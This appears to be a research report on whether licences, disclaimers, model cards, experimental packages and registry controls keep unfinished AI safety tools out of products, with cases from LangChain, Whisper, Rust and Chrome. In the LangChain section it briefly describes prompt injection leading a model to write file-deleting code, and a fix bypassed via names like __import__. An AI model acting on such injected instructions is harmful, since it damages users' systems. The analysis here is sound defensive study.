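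Defenders of responsible-use licences have mostly answered a different criticism, that terms such as "harm" are too vague to enforce. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, challenges critics to name the legal rule that would leave a vague term with no effect. But Mitchell also sees gaps in how RAIL licences provide for enforcement, and in *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) wonders how far the drafters wanted to pursue unethical users and how far they wanted to express concern.

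Mitchell's point about vagueness and Henderson and Lemley's point about ownership could both be right. "Research only" is clearer than most ethical terms, though people would dispute whether it covers company laboratories and free public trials. Clear wording doesn't help if the maker has no legal rights to license.

McDuff and colleagues (2024) make a more practical case for these licences. Governments legislate slowly and in general terms, while a model's makers know its weaknesses and can restrict its use on the day they release it. That argument works best if users comply voluntarily, because makers have hardly tried to compel them. As of 2025, the only enforcement Henderson and Lemley had found was the suspension of some accounts on hosted services, which would not stop a company from running a downloaded guard model on its own servers.

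Large AI companies also have a reason not to sue. Many trained their models on material from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. Winning a case over their own terms of use could strengthen the claims against them. A university group that releases a toxicity classifier may not have this problem, but it is less likely to have the money to sue or a way to discover the breach.

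A restrictive licence is easier to enforce on a guardrail library, because the library consists of code. Besides the American model-railway case, Jewitt and colleagues cite in their 2026 audit *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), in which a French appeals court ordered a telecoms company to pay substantial damages for violating an open-source licence. A maker who wants a research-only rule to hold should therefore apply it to the code as well as the weights, although a developer who takes only the weights and writes new code to run them would avoid the restriction on the code.

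The lack of lawsuits probably affects individual programmers more than companies with legal departments. Stalnaker and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers gave licence compliance a low priority, partly because enforcement is rare. By contrast, *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley's guide for companies and their in-house lawyers, warns that "open weight" doesn't mean "open source" and that deploying such models raises its own legal questions. A cautious lawyer may reject a research-only model without deciding whether a court would enforce the restriction, and that decision wouldn't show up on GitHub.

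### Stable Diffusion's change of licence

Stable Diffusion's makers replaced a research-only licence with one that allows commercial use. Esser's update, with a licence dated 22 August 2022, preserves both versions. The old licence, only a few lines long, reserved all rights, forbade sharing the weights without consent, and provided them "for research purposes only". The makers also gave the weights only to academic researchers who asked for them.

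The new licence lets anyone use, sell and share the model, subject to the prohibited uses in CreativeML Open RAIL-M. The makers' view of the model's readiness changed much less. Their new README acknowledges that commercial use is allowed but advises against putting the weights into products without further safety mechanisms. It adds: "The weights are research artifacts and should be treated as such." The binding rule had become advice, and companies went on to build public services on the model.

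Adapted versions also multiplied. McDuff and colleagues found that the number of models with RAIL licences rose from 209 in September 2022 to 4,035 in January 2023. Image generators were the most common type, which they attribute to Stable Diffusion. These figures alone don't show that the old licence had been holding developers back.

The makers changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the licence. They published weights that they had previously supplied only on request, so most developers couldn't have used the model before, whatever its licence. In the same update, Esser added a newer version of the model, the safety checker and an invisible watermark, and recommended the Diffusers library as a simple way to run it. The old README had already promised a public release under a more permissive licence, so some developers may have waited for that. The case shows that developers wanted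 the model and weren't put off by advice to treat it as a research artefact. It doesn't show what they would have done if the weights had been freely downloadable under a research-only licence.

Other makers have loosened their terms too. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model with behavioural restrictions and its later R1 model under the MIT licence. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) first published Dolma, a dataset for training language models, under a licence that restricted its use. McDuff and colleagues (2025) explain that moving Dolma to a more permissive licence allowed Ai2 to release OLMo, a family of models trained on it, under the Apache licence. Ai2 could have ignored a restriction that only it was likely to enforce. Its decision to change the licence instead suggests that restrictive terms can influence an organisation that checks them.

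### How to tell whether a licence deters

A better test would use a model whose maker changed the licence but kept the weights the same and just as easy to download. Researchers could count the new projects that load the model each month, and compare any change in that number with the change for similar models whose licences stayed the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 new projects a month use a toxicity classifier under a research-only licence, and 180 a month use it after its maker switches to Apache. Similar classifiers grow from 100 to 140 over the same period. The first classifier would probably have reached 140 without the switch, so the new licence brought in about 40 extra projects a month. The research-only licence would therefore have kept out 40 of 180 potential projects, or 22%.

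Researchers should also look at who the new users are, because a research-only rule should hold back companies much more than universities. If adoption by both rises by the same proportion after the switch to a less restrictive licence, publicity about the new licence is a more likely explanation than the licence itself.

Another approach is to compare models of several sizes from the same family and generation, where only some sizes have a restrictive licence. If developers avoid the restricted sizes and choose the next one up or down, the licence is probably the reason. Stalnaker and colleagues found a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family under a research licence and a much larger one under the company's general licence, but those two differ too much in size and age for a fair comparison.

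Public code would show only part of a restrictive licence's effect, because the companies most likely to obey a licence also tend to keep their code private. Some of these companies require staff to get legal approval before using an outside model. Their records of refused requests, with the reasons, would be the most direct evidence that licences deter use, and researchers could ask to see them in confidence.

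## Do warnings, model cards and separate experimental packages change what developers do?

A maker who keeps a permissive licence can still make a disclaimer harder to miss by writing a fuller model card, moving unfinished code into a separate package, or having the program print a warning when it runs. Developers seem to respond most to labels that interrupt their work, and much less to pages they can skip. But the available studies measured downloads, corrected code or documentation quality, and nobody seems to have measured whether any of these labels keeps an unready safety tool out of products.

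### Why LangChain split off its experimental code

Some components in early versions of LangChain's main library automatically ran code written by a model. PALChain, for example, answers a question by asking a model for a short Python program and running it. If an attacker slips an instruction into the question, the model may write a program that deletes files instead.

By mid-2023 several of these components had CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. That July, LangChain announced on GitHub that it would move everything that had a CVE or ran arbitrary Python or database commands into a new package, langchain-experimental. It listed four flaws that the move would address, two of them in PALChain. Users had a week to change their programs before LangChain removed the components from the main library.

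In its blog announcement, LangChain (2023) said it was separating experimental code from its main library, which it wanted to be smaller and free of known flaws. It also wanted contributors to be able to publish experimental ideas without anyone mistaking them for production-ready code. The split was also meant to get more unfinished code published, since LangChain said it had been slow to accept experimental features and hoped to speed this up.

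The description of LangChain's experimental package has the research-only disclaimer, followed by a warning that parts of the code may be dangerous outside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a program can't reach other files or systems. It also tells developers not to assume that a component is safe because it has no security notice. For about five weeks after the first release, developers had little warning beyond the package's name. LangChain added a security notice to the README on 29 August 2023, according to a copy of the project's files.

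### The safety filters in the package

Langchain-experimental also contained safety tools. LangChain's reference documentation lists a moderation module that uses Amazon Comprehend, a commercial text-analysis service, to check for personal data, toxicity and unsafe prompts. Another uses a Microsoft library to replace personal data with other values. A third uses a small classifier from Hugging Face to detect prompt injection.

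These filters had the same warning as PALChain, although their risks are different. A prompt-injection detector is unlikely to delete files, but it may miss attacks or block harmless messages. LangChain's warning doesn't cover accuracy, so a developer who followed it by running the detector in a sandbox and consulting a security team might still not learn how often the detector was wrong.

LangChain also described the detector more confidently elsewhere. It introduces its guide, *Hugging Face prompt injection identification*, as showing "how to prevent prompt injection attacks". The guide's first command installs langchain-experimental and several other packages with the `--quiet` option, which hides most of the installer's messages. The Russian bank Sber repeats the guide in its developer documentation (2024), under the same title and with the same command. A developer who copies the command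 from either page gets the package without visiting the page that has the warning.

The classifier has its own model card, which is even easier to miss. LangChain's reference documentation names a model from deepset, the guide gives one from Laiyer as the default, and LangChain's source code has one from Protect AI. A developer who relied on the default could therefore get a different detector with a different model card after an upgrade, without changing any code.

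### What the separation achieved

Security scanners usually look up flaws by package name, so once PALChain was no longer in the main library, a company that used only that library would no longer get alerts about it. The company also no longer had PALChain code on its servers that its developers had never asked for.

Developers who wanted the experimental components now had to install a second package and write `langchain_experimental` in their code. Using them therefore became an explicit choice, and anyone who later works on the program will see "experimental" in the import line, even if they never open the README.

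Developers with working applications also noticed the move. In the GitHub discussion, one user whose application was built on two of the affected agents (programs in which a model chooses the steps) asked whether to look for other options. Another found that the old import no longer worked and asked for a workaround. Both mainly wanted to keep their programs running. These comments are too few to show how many developers dropped the components, but researchers could estimate the number by counting the public projects that used PALChain before the split and checking how many switched to the new package.

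Moving the components to langchain-experimental didn't make them safer. LangChain told users there were "zero changes to functionality" in what it moved, and more flaws followed. By June 2026, ecosyste.ms listed five security advisories for the package, all for flaws that let an attacker run code.

Three of the five flaws were closely connected. The first was in PALChain, one of the components that had prompted the move. LangChain fixed it, but according to the security company Safety, attackers could bypass the fix with special Python names such as `__import__`. The next fix was also incomplete and left a way to run Python "without an opt-in step". In another case, a maths component passed untrusted text to a function that could run it as code.

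Flaws like these are common in software built on language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 and found that code injection was the most frequent type of weakness. LangChain's continued flaws show that moving dangerous code into a package with a new name doesn't remove the need to fix or delete it. Because such flaws are common, they don't show that the split made LangChain's developers careless.

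A separate package also protects only the developers who explicitly choose to install it. A developer who installs another package that depends on langchain-experimental may get the experimental code without choosing it. Other sites may contradict the warning. In December 2025, DepScope rated version 0.4.1 "safe to use". That version came after the fixes for the known flaws, but a developer could easily take the rating as approval for production.

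LangChain has since stopped maintaining the package. Its last version, from May 2026, opens with a notice that the package is being wound down. Downloads continued after that, but many probably came from automated builds, which install packages without anyone reading the notice.

### How often model cards contain a warning

A model card can only influence developers if it contains a warning. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) collected data on the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

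The team used keywords to identify the sections of each card and software to group sentences by topic. Only 17.4% of the cards had a section on limitations, and 11.6% of those sections had a disclaimer, such as that the model was "not intended for production" or was no substitute for a medical diagnosis. So only about 2% of all cards had a disclaimer in that section, though some others had one under intended uses.

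Disclaimers were much more common on popular models. Among the 100 most-downloaded models with cards, 39 had a limitations section, and about 35 of those sections had a disclaimer. Models can therefore be very popular despite a disclaimer. This doesn't mean that disclaimers attract users, since large organisations probably release more of the popular models and also write more careful cards.

Nearly all popular models now have a model card, but the content of the cards is less consistent. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found cards for 993 of the top 1,000 models on Hugging Face. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of a sample of 100 cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs, while several other categories important for transparency each appeared in fewer than half.

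OpenAI rules out deployment on the model cards for two versions of CLIP, but Stalnaker and colleagues found that the card for another version, which takes larger images, contained little besides some technical settings. That version had 5.8 million downloads when they collected their data in July 2024. A developer who chose it could have read the whole card without learning that OpenAI advised against deploying CLIP.

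### An experiment with fuller model cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how many people download a model. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words, and the team published the cards in two batches in November 2022. For comparison, they left the poor cards of 92 similar models unchanged.

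They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and subtracted the change in the comparison group to remove general trends in traffic. The results differed between the batches:

| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | no significant change |

In the second batch, the 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from 10.6% to 47.5%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In the larger first batch, the new cards made no visible difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and would also have affected the comparison models. With so few models, a couple of unusual ones could explain the difference between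 the batches.

The bigger problem for judging disclaimers is that the team measured downloads, not appropriate use. Downloads would rise if a new card attracted 100 researchers and, as a disclaimer is meant to do, persuaded 30 companies not to deploy the model. They would also rise if the card made the model look more professional and 30 extra companies deployed it against advice.

The new cards also changed many things at once, including the description and the instructions for use. A test of disclaimers would need to compare two equally detailed cards for the same kind of model, one with a prominent section on limits and one without, and track what developers built.

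### Do developers read the documentation?

Developers say they want good documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine-learning systems. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, who wanted to know where a model came from, whether they could reproduce its results, and how easily they could move it to their own systems. They complained of missing information and of models that performed worse than their makers claimed.

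If makers often overstate a model's performance, developers have good reason to run their own tests and give the card less weight. Those who do may learn more about a filter than they would from its disclaimer. But interviews don't measure how often people read a warning or change their plans because of it.

Bhat and colleagues observed behaviour more directly, though they studied people who write documentation. They built DocML, a tool that displays a model card beside the code while a data scientist works. It explains what belongs in each section, links to good examples, and flags empty sections before the user exports the card. The team gave 16 people a flawed card to improve, eight with DocML and eight without.

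Three of the eight people with DocML added information on ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. This suggests that DocML had an effect, but if it had none and three people were going to add such information anyway, there would still be a one in ten chance that all three were in the DocML group.

The experiment also gives a rare measure of how closely people read a card. Bhat and colleagues had planted three contradictions between each card and its code, for a total of 24 in each group. The people with DocML corrected nine and the others corrected ten, so both groups left more than half in place, even though improving the documentation was part of their task. They had only about 20 minutes for each of two tasks, but a programmer choosing a filter may spend even less time on the card.

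Bhat and colleagues point out that a laboratory is a poor place to test a nudge like this, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. Placement did seem to matter, since six of the eight people using DocML read the short explanations beside the sections they were writing. Makers of safety tools could likewise state a filter's limits next to the setting they affect.

### Whisper in hospitals

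Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model, is one of the best-documented cases of companies deploying a model despite a specific warning, although it isn't a safety tool. OpenAI advised against using it in "high-risk domains" and in decisions where inaccurate transcripts could lead to seriously flawed outcomes. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a tool built on Whisper to record what patients and doctors said, according to *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, Associated Press, 2024). Nabla, which makes the tool, estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

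The warning described a real fault in Whisper, which sometimes invents text, especially during pauses or background noise. In more than 13,000 clear audio clips, researchers found 187 inventions, a rate of about 1.4%. They judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning. In one case, Whisper invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

Nabla knew about the fault. Raison and Humeau explained in their reply, *How Nabla uses Whisper*, that the company had trained its own model on top of Whisper with 7,000 hours of medical recordings. They described Whisper's limits as "exactly why" Nabla had spent three years and $5 million on this work. Those limits can't explain all three years, because OpenAI had released Whisper only about two years earlier. But the reply suggests that knowing about a model's faults can lead a company to add safeguards, even if it doesn't stop the company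 from deploying the model.

One of Nabla's safeguards splits each medical note into separate facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and what is known about the patient. This can catch errors the software makes when summarising the transcript, but it is less likely to catch errors in the transcript itself, because a drug invented there would appear in both texts. Nabla therefore also relies on clinicians to review and edit each note soon after the visit, while they still remember it.

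The clinicians usually can't check the recording, since Nabla deletes it by default. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press that this removes the evidence needed to find mistakes. Nabla responds that keeping recordings of every visit would create worse privacy problems, and that clinicians can choose to store one if their employer allows it and the patient consents. Nabla also says hallucination has "never been reported as a significant issue" in 9 million visits. This is weak reassurance, because clinicians can report only the errors they notice.

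Nabla then tested its model on the 187 clips in which Whisper had invented text. Reviewers checked the new transcripts three times and found no invented text (Nabla, 2024). This is good evidence that Nabla's model doesn't simply repeat Whisper's errors, but it is little help in estimating how often the model makes errors of its own. Even if the clips had been a random sample, finding no invented text in 187 of them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, slightly higher than Whisper's.

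The hospitals may never have seen OpenAI's warning, because they bought a medical product from Nabla and had no need to visit Whisper's page. Oracle and Microsoft also offer Whisper through their cloud services, so other companies stood between OpenAI and the people affected by the errors. Nabla put its own reminder to review each note inside the product, where clinicians see it when they can act on it.

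### Where and when a warning appears

Research on security warnings supports showing a warning when someone is about to act. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to real users. People ignored only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser couldn't confirm that a connection was secure, they ignored a third of Firefox's warnings but 70% of Chrome's.

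A warning that interrupts a task can stop most people from continuing, and its design may matter a great deal. But the two browsers have different users, which could explain part of the gap. Browser users can also usually go to another site easily, while a developer who gives up a filter may have to build a new one.

Developers can respond to warnings. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 53 participants wrote encryption code. When some chose an insecure method, the programming library itself displayed a warning and suggested better code. Of those who received this advice, 73% fixed the problem.

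That figure probably overstates what a research-only disclaimer could achieve. The participants could follow the advice by changing a few lines, whereas a developer told that a filter isn't ready for production may have nothing to replace it with. Advice such as "test this on your own users' messages" is closer to what worked in the experiment.

The table compares the places where a maker can put a warning.

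| Place | When developers see it | How they can miss it | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | when they choose the tool | another package installs the tool, or they copy a command from a guide | companies adopted NeMo Guardrails while its warning was up |
| Model card | when they choose the model | the code downloads the model by name, or the card is empty | fuller cards raised downloads in one batch of two |
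| Package name | whenever they read the import line | another package imports it | users of LangChain had to change their code |
| Message at install | when they install by hand | quiet mode, or an automated build | no known measurement |
| Warning at run time | when they run the program | nobody reads the server's log | 73% of warned programmers fixed their code |
| Required flag | before the tool will work | they copy the flag with the sample code | no known measurement; browser warnings are the closest comparison |

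Developers can see a tool's README and model card early, when plans are still easy to change, but only if they visit its page. A run-time warning can reach people who got the tool through another package, but it may come too late if they have already built a product around the tool. Developers also soon ignore a message that appears every time the tool starts.

A required flag is a setting that the developer must switch on before the tool will run, which makes it harder to overlook than a message. Reviewers can also search the code for it. LangChain's third linked flaw shows that security researchers may treat the lack of such a step as a fault in itself.

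Developers can copy a flag without thinking. If every tutorial includes `allow_experimental=True`, newcomers will paste it too. A more specific name might help. Detoxify's makers want human moderators to use its scores, so they could require a setting called `human_review=True` before the library returns any. A developer building an automatic filter would then have to write something false in the code, where colleagues could see it. Some would do it anyway, but they would know about the condition.

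## Can registries and platforms keep experimental tools out of products?

A registry can refuse to supply experimental software, which is a stronger control than a setting like `allow_experimental=True` that a developer can paste into a program without thinking. Blocking installation stops some new users. Labels that don't change what the installer does seem to have much less effect, and hardly any control affects products that already contain a copy. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software packages and web browsers, so applying it to safety tools is an inference.

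### What each control makes a developer do

Registries differ in the details, but the main controls work roughly as follows.

| Control | What the maker does | What happens at installation | How a developer can still get the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release version | adds a suffix such as `b1` to the version number | Python's installer, pip, skips it if an ordinary version fits | ask for pre-releases or name the exact version |
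| Maturity classifier | selects "Alpha" or "Beta" in the package's data | nothing changes | install as usual |
| Deprecation notice | attaches a message to a release or package | npm, the JavaScript registry, prints a warning and installs it | install as usual |
| Yanking | withdraws a release from normal selection | Cargo, the Rust package manager, skips it | use an old lock file or download it directly |
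| Archiving | marks the project as closed to changes | usually nothing changes | install as usual |
| Gating | sets conditions for downloading | the download fails without an approved account | accept the conditions or find a copy |
| Removal | deletes the files | the download fails | find a copy |

The pre-release rule is the only one here that steers developers away from unfinished software by default. But if a package has no ordinary version, pip installs the newest pre-release anyway, so a maker who wants pip to skip an experimental version also has to offer a finished one.

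NVIDIA called NeMo Guardrails 0.12.0 a beta in the README but gave it an ordinary version number, so pip treated it as a finished release. Adding a beta suffix to every version wouldn't have helped, because pip installs a pre-release when a package has no finished release. Nobody seems to have measured how many developers avoid unfinished packages because pip skips pre-releases by default.

### Version numbers below 1.0

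The best-measured maturity label is the version number. By convention, a version below 1.0 is still in initial development, and its maker may change anything at any time. Installers don't warn about such versions, so the number works much like a registry classifier.

In *Lost in Zero Space*, Decan and Mens (2021) examined about 1.6 million packages in four registries, using data released in January 2020. They counted only the dependencies that a package needs to install and run, not those used just for testing.

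| Registry | Packages still below 1.0 | Share of required packages below 1.0 | Dependent packages that rely on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (Rust) | 92.4% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 42.5% | 38.5% | 43.5% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | about 76% | 29.5% | 22.4% |
| Packagist (PHP) | 30% | 19.2% | 13.4% |

The first two columns would be about the same if developers ignored version numbers, and in Cargo and npm they nearly are. In RubyGems, packages below 1.0 are much rarer among packages that others rely on than in the registry as a whole. This may be because Ruby developers avoid them, or because popular packages are more likely to reach 1.0.

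Among packages that others depend on, Decan and Mens found no practical difference in the number of dependents between those below version 1.0 and those above it. The typical package in each group had one dependent. The averages differ because a few very popular packages have passed 1.0. In Cargo, for instance, the average was 4.6 below 1.0 and 10.7 above it.

Developers also accept new versions of these packages automatically. Depending on the registry, 74% to 97% of the requirements for packages below version 1.0 allowed at least small updates without the developer's approval. Decan and Mens point out that the convention would call for specifying an exact version.

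One reason to ignore the version number is that it is a poor guide to quality. Fewer than one package in ten moved from below 1.0 to above it, and many of those that stayed below were mature and actively maintained. In Cargo, a developer who avoided every package below 1.0 would have almost none left to use.

Registries can change a package's label far more easily than they can change the software. In 2014, npm's maintainers made its setup command start new packages at version 1.0.0 instead of 0.1.0. The share of packages below 1.0 then fell from 85.5% to 42.5% by the end of 2019. The new default changed how developers numbered their packages, but it probably didn't make their first releases any more finished.

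### Deprecated packages

A deprecation notice is a warning to users to stop relying on a package, usually because its developer no longer maintains it. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (Zhong, He et al., 2024) used PyPI data from early 2023, when the registry had no formal way to deprecate a whole package. Developers instead put the notice in the README or archived the project on GitHub, which adds a banner to its page. Since January 2025, they have also been able to mark a project as archived on PyPI.

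In a survey of 106 developers whose packages depended on a deprecated one, two-thirds didn't know about the deprecation notice, even though it had been public for at least six months. More than two-thirds rarely or never checked whether their dependencies were still maintained. Nearly 90% wanted to be told about deprecations, preferably through a warning at installation or an email.

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether users see notices on a project's page. It probably understates how many would see a research-only disclaimer, because a disclaimer may be there from the start, while a deprecation notice often appears after the developer has adopted the package. The survey was also small, and about 5% of the people invited replied.

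The notices seemed to have some effect. Zhong and colleagues compared deprecated packages with inactive ones that had no notice, matching packages that shared a dependency and had similar numbers of GitHub stars. After adjusting for age, contributors and other differences, the net change in the number of dependent packages was about 1.15 lower for packages with a notice. That difference matters because many packages have only one or two dependents. But developers may be more likely to announce a deprecation when a better replacement exists, in which case some users would have left anyway.

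Of 103,733 inactive packages, only 1,596 had an explicit notice saying they were inactive. Developers' main reasons for not posting one were a lack of time and uncertainty about how to announce it. Some also didn't know whether anyone still used their package.

npm shows the warning during installation, as the Python developers asked, but many projects keep deprecated releases. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites a count by Cogo and colleagues in which 27% of packages with dependencies relied directly on a deprecated release and 54% did so through other packages. In 31% of the packages with a deprecated release, the maker offered no replacement release, so developers who saw the warning may have had nothing to switch to. A team would face the same problem if told that the only filter it can find is experimental.

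### Yanked releases

Yanking is stronger because the installer acts on it. When a maker yanks a Rust release, Cargo removes it from the index it uses to choose versions. If the maker has yanked version 2.5.6 of a package, for example, a new project that asks for version 2.5 might get 2.5.5. If no other version fits, the installation fails. Yanking is weaker on PyPI, since pip will still install a yanked release if a developer asks for that exact version.

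*An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry* (Li, Cogo and Bezemer, 2022) examined all 48,823 packages on Rust's registry in October 2020. Developers had yanked 3.7% of releases, and 9.6% of packages had at least one yanked release. Another 4,158 releases (1.4%) could no longer be built from the registry because a release they depended on was no longer available. One developer accounted for 39% of these after yanking old versions of `ring`, an encryption package, simply because they were no longer supported.

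Yanking a release does stop installations, sometimes including ones its maker may not have considered. Li and colleagues report that 46% of packages "directly adopted" a yanked release, but this figure doesn't show that anyone used one. They counted every package whose stated requirements a yanked release would satisfy, and Cargo would normally choose a different release for such a package.

Existing products are the main exception. After a successful build, Cargo records the exact version of every dependency in a lock file. The next build reuses those versions, even if their makers have since yanked them. Finished applications usually keep a lock file so that every build gives the same result.

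If the maker of an experimental filter yanked every release, a student trying to install it for a new research project would get an error, but a company that already used the filter in its chatbot could keep rebuilding the chatbot with it. The company also might not learn why the filter was yanked, since makers gave a reason for only 5.3% of the packages with a yanked release.

### A separate compiler for unfinished features

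Rust's developers make it much harder to start using unfinished parts of the language itself. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, comes in a stable version, which most developers are supposed to use, and a "nightly" version with unstable features that may change or disappear. To use one of these features, a developer has to install the nightly version and also name the feature in the code.

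In *Demystifying Compiler Unstable Feature Usage and Impacts in the Rust Ecosystem*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked 592,183 versions of Rust packages for unstable compiler features. About 12% used these features directly, and 90% of those used at least one that had not become stable. They also found unstable features in the main code of Android, Linux and Firefox, so Rust's barrier to using them didn't keep them out of major products.

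Dependencies spread the features further. About 19% of package versions got one through a dependency that switched it on by default. The total could reach 44% if we also count direct use and features that are on only under certain settings. That is an upper limit, because no single build would use all of those settings.

The barrier may still have deterred many developers. The study has no count of those who gave up on a feature because it needed the nightly compiler. Far more Rust packages rely on something below version 1.0 than use an unstable feature, which fits the idea that a practical obstacle deters people more than a label does. But the two figures aren't really comparable, since most programs need other packages and few need experimental language features.

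Removing a feature that people rely on can break their software. Removed or unrecognised features could prevent up to 12% of the package versions from compiling, and one version of the `redox_syscall` package caused 41,750 of these failures. Li and colleagues recommend that Rust's developers keep abandoned features working, with a warning, unless they are unsafe. That would spare users a lot of trouble, but it would also make experimental features nearly permanent.

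### How vendor prefixes became permanent

Web browsers are the clearest example of experimental features becoming permanent. Browser makers used to add a prefix to the names of features that weren't yet part of a web standard. In CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, the prefix `-webkit-` marked features from WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari. Web developers could write `-webkit-box` to arrange items on a page before the standard version, `flex`, was ready.

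The browser prefix was a label that developers had to type each time, like "experimental" in a package name. Browser makers expected websites to switch to the standard name later, and planned to drop the prefixed name after that. Alex Russell, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, said in a passage quoted by CSS-Tricks that people thought the prefixes' ugliness would discourage lasting use, but that it didn't.

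WebKit's *Updating Our Prefixing Policy* reports that many websites came to depend on prefixed features, often using only the prefixed name. A browser that dropped the prefix would have broken those sites for its own users. Other browsers displayed the sites badly, so their makers felt pressure to support WebKit's prefixes too.

Firefox's developers gave in and supported WebKit's prefixes after a trial. In 2015 they turned the prefixes on for a short list of websites that depended on them, and the sites became usable. Holbert (2015), in *Intent to implement & ship*, then proposed supporting the most common prefixes on all sites because "a good chunk of the web" relied on them. The developers turned this on by default the following year.

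A colleague suggested showing web developers a warning when they used a prefix. Holbert gave three reasons against it. The developers who most needed the warning wouldn't see it, because they weren't testing their sites in Firefox. Those who did see it would have no reason to act, because every major browser was going to support the features. And the warning would often be wrong, because many sites used prefixes responsibly, alongside the standard version. The first reason also applies to a safety tool that prints a warning to a log nobody reads.

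The features have since become part of a standard. WHATWG, which maintains web standards, lists `-webkit-` features that browsers must support so that existing sites work. Holbert (2025) still described such features as required in September 2025. MDN's *WebKit (-webkit-) vendor-prefixed CSS extensions*, a reference page for web developers, advises against using the non-standard ones on production websites.

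Sivonen, in *Vendor Prefixes Are Hurting the Web*, argued that prefixes harmed web authors, users and competition between browsers. Russell (2011), in *Vendor Prefixes Are A Rousing Success*, replied that Sivonen had counted the harm but ignored the value of prefixes in speeding up the development of CSS. Both could be right, Sivonen about the harm and Russell about the value. Prefixes quickly got new features to a very large number of developers, and browser makers could not withdraw the prefixes because so many developers used them.

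### Origin trials

Chrome's replacement, the origin trial, limits who can use an experimental feature, for how long and how much. Google's *Origin Trials*, a draft specification, describes earlier experiments as having become "burned-in" partly because they were too widely available. A trial works like this:

1. A web developer registers a site's address, or origin, and receives a token, which is a digitally signed piece of text naming the site and the feature.
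2. The developer puts the token in the site's pages.
3. When someone visits, Chrome checks the signature, the address and the expiry date. If they are valid, it switches the feature on for that page.
4. Chrome's makers count how often sites use the feature. If it exceeds 0.5% of all Chrome page loads, they switch it off everywhere.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, lets an origin trial of a feature run for about 24 weeks, according to its *Running an Origin Trial*, and the feature's makers must show substantial progress to get an extension. Chromium also used to turn off every feature for a week when its trial ended, even if the feature was about to become permanent. A site that relied on the feature would have been broken for that week.

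Google Chrome's *Origin Trials Guide for Web Developers* allows live use in "limited production experiments", and large sites can take part if they show the trial feature to only a small share of their visitors. In most cases nobody reviews an application. Joining a trial takes little effort, but the trial makes it risky to build anything important on the feature.

The token also limits spread through dependencies. A popular code library can include an experimental feature, but the feature stays off on any website that has not registered. One participant in *Intent to Ship*, the 2016 discussion about launching the system, thought it looked safe for this reason. In some trials, however, Google Chrome now lets providers of embedded services register once and use a feature across many sites.

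No one seems to have counted how many experimental features became permanent by accident before and after the change. The best evidence that the shutoff deters deployment comes from people who wanted an exemption. Giuca, who wrote *Proposal* (2020), was working on a Chrome feature that let apps take payments. The team had cancelled its trial at the last minute because exceeding the cap might cut off an app's only source of income without warning. Giuca expected no real-world use until the team removed that risk, because developers were reluctant to put a payment system into production that Chrome might switch off.

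That reluctance is what the maker of a research-only tool wants, and here it came from a believable threat to withdraw the feature. But the threat could easily weaken. One participant in the discussion replied that the time limit was negotiable and the usage cap probably was too. Another, Mike West, pointed out that large companies have a reason to prepare for a change only if they believe Chrome will remove the feature. Giuca called the possible outcome a "game of chicken", in which sites refuse to change and Chrome's makers have to decide whether to break them.

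### Which parts would work for downloadable models?

Once a developer has registered for an origin trial, Chrome checks tokens on the visitor's device without contacting a server. The usage cap and the remote shutoff do need a central service to collect reports and send out instructions.

| Part of the trial | Needs a central server? | How it could work for a downloaded guard model |
|---|---|---|
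| Registration | once, at the start | gating already does something similar |
| Token with an expiry date | only to issue it | the library refuses to start after the date, unless someone removes the check |
| Cap on total use | yes, continuously | every copy has to report its use |
| Remote shutoff | yes | every copy has to ask for instructions and obey them |

The bigger obstacle is that companies using a safety tool control the software that would do the checking. In an origin trial, the visitor's browser grants or refuses the feature, and the website's developer can't edit that browser. A company that downloads a guardrail library runs it on its own servers and can delete a check from the code. Model weights are even harder to protect, because a developer can load them with a different program that doesn't have the check.

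An expiry date could still help with developers who aren't trying to get around it. Automated builds probably still download old versions of NeMo Guardrails. If those versions had expired, somebody at each project would have had to look at the tool again and upgrade it, replace it or deliberately remove the date.

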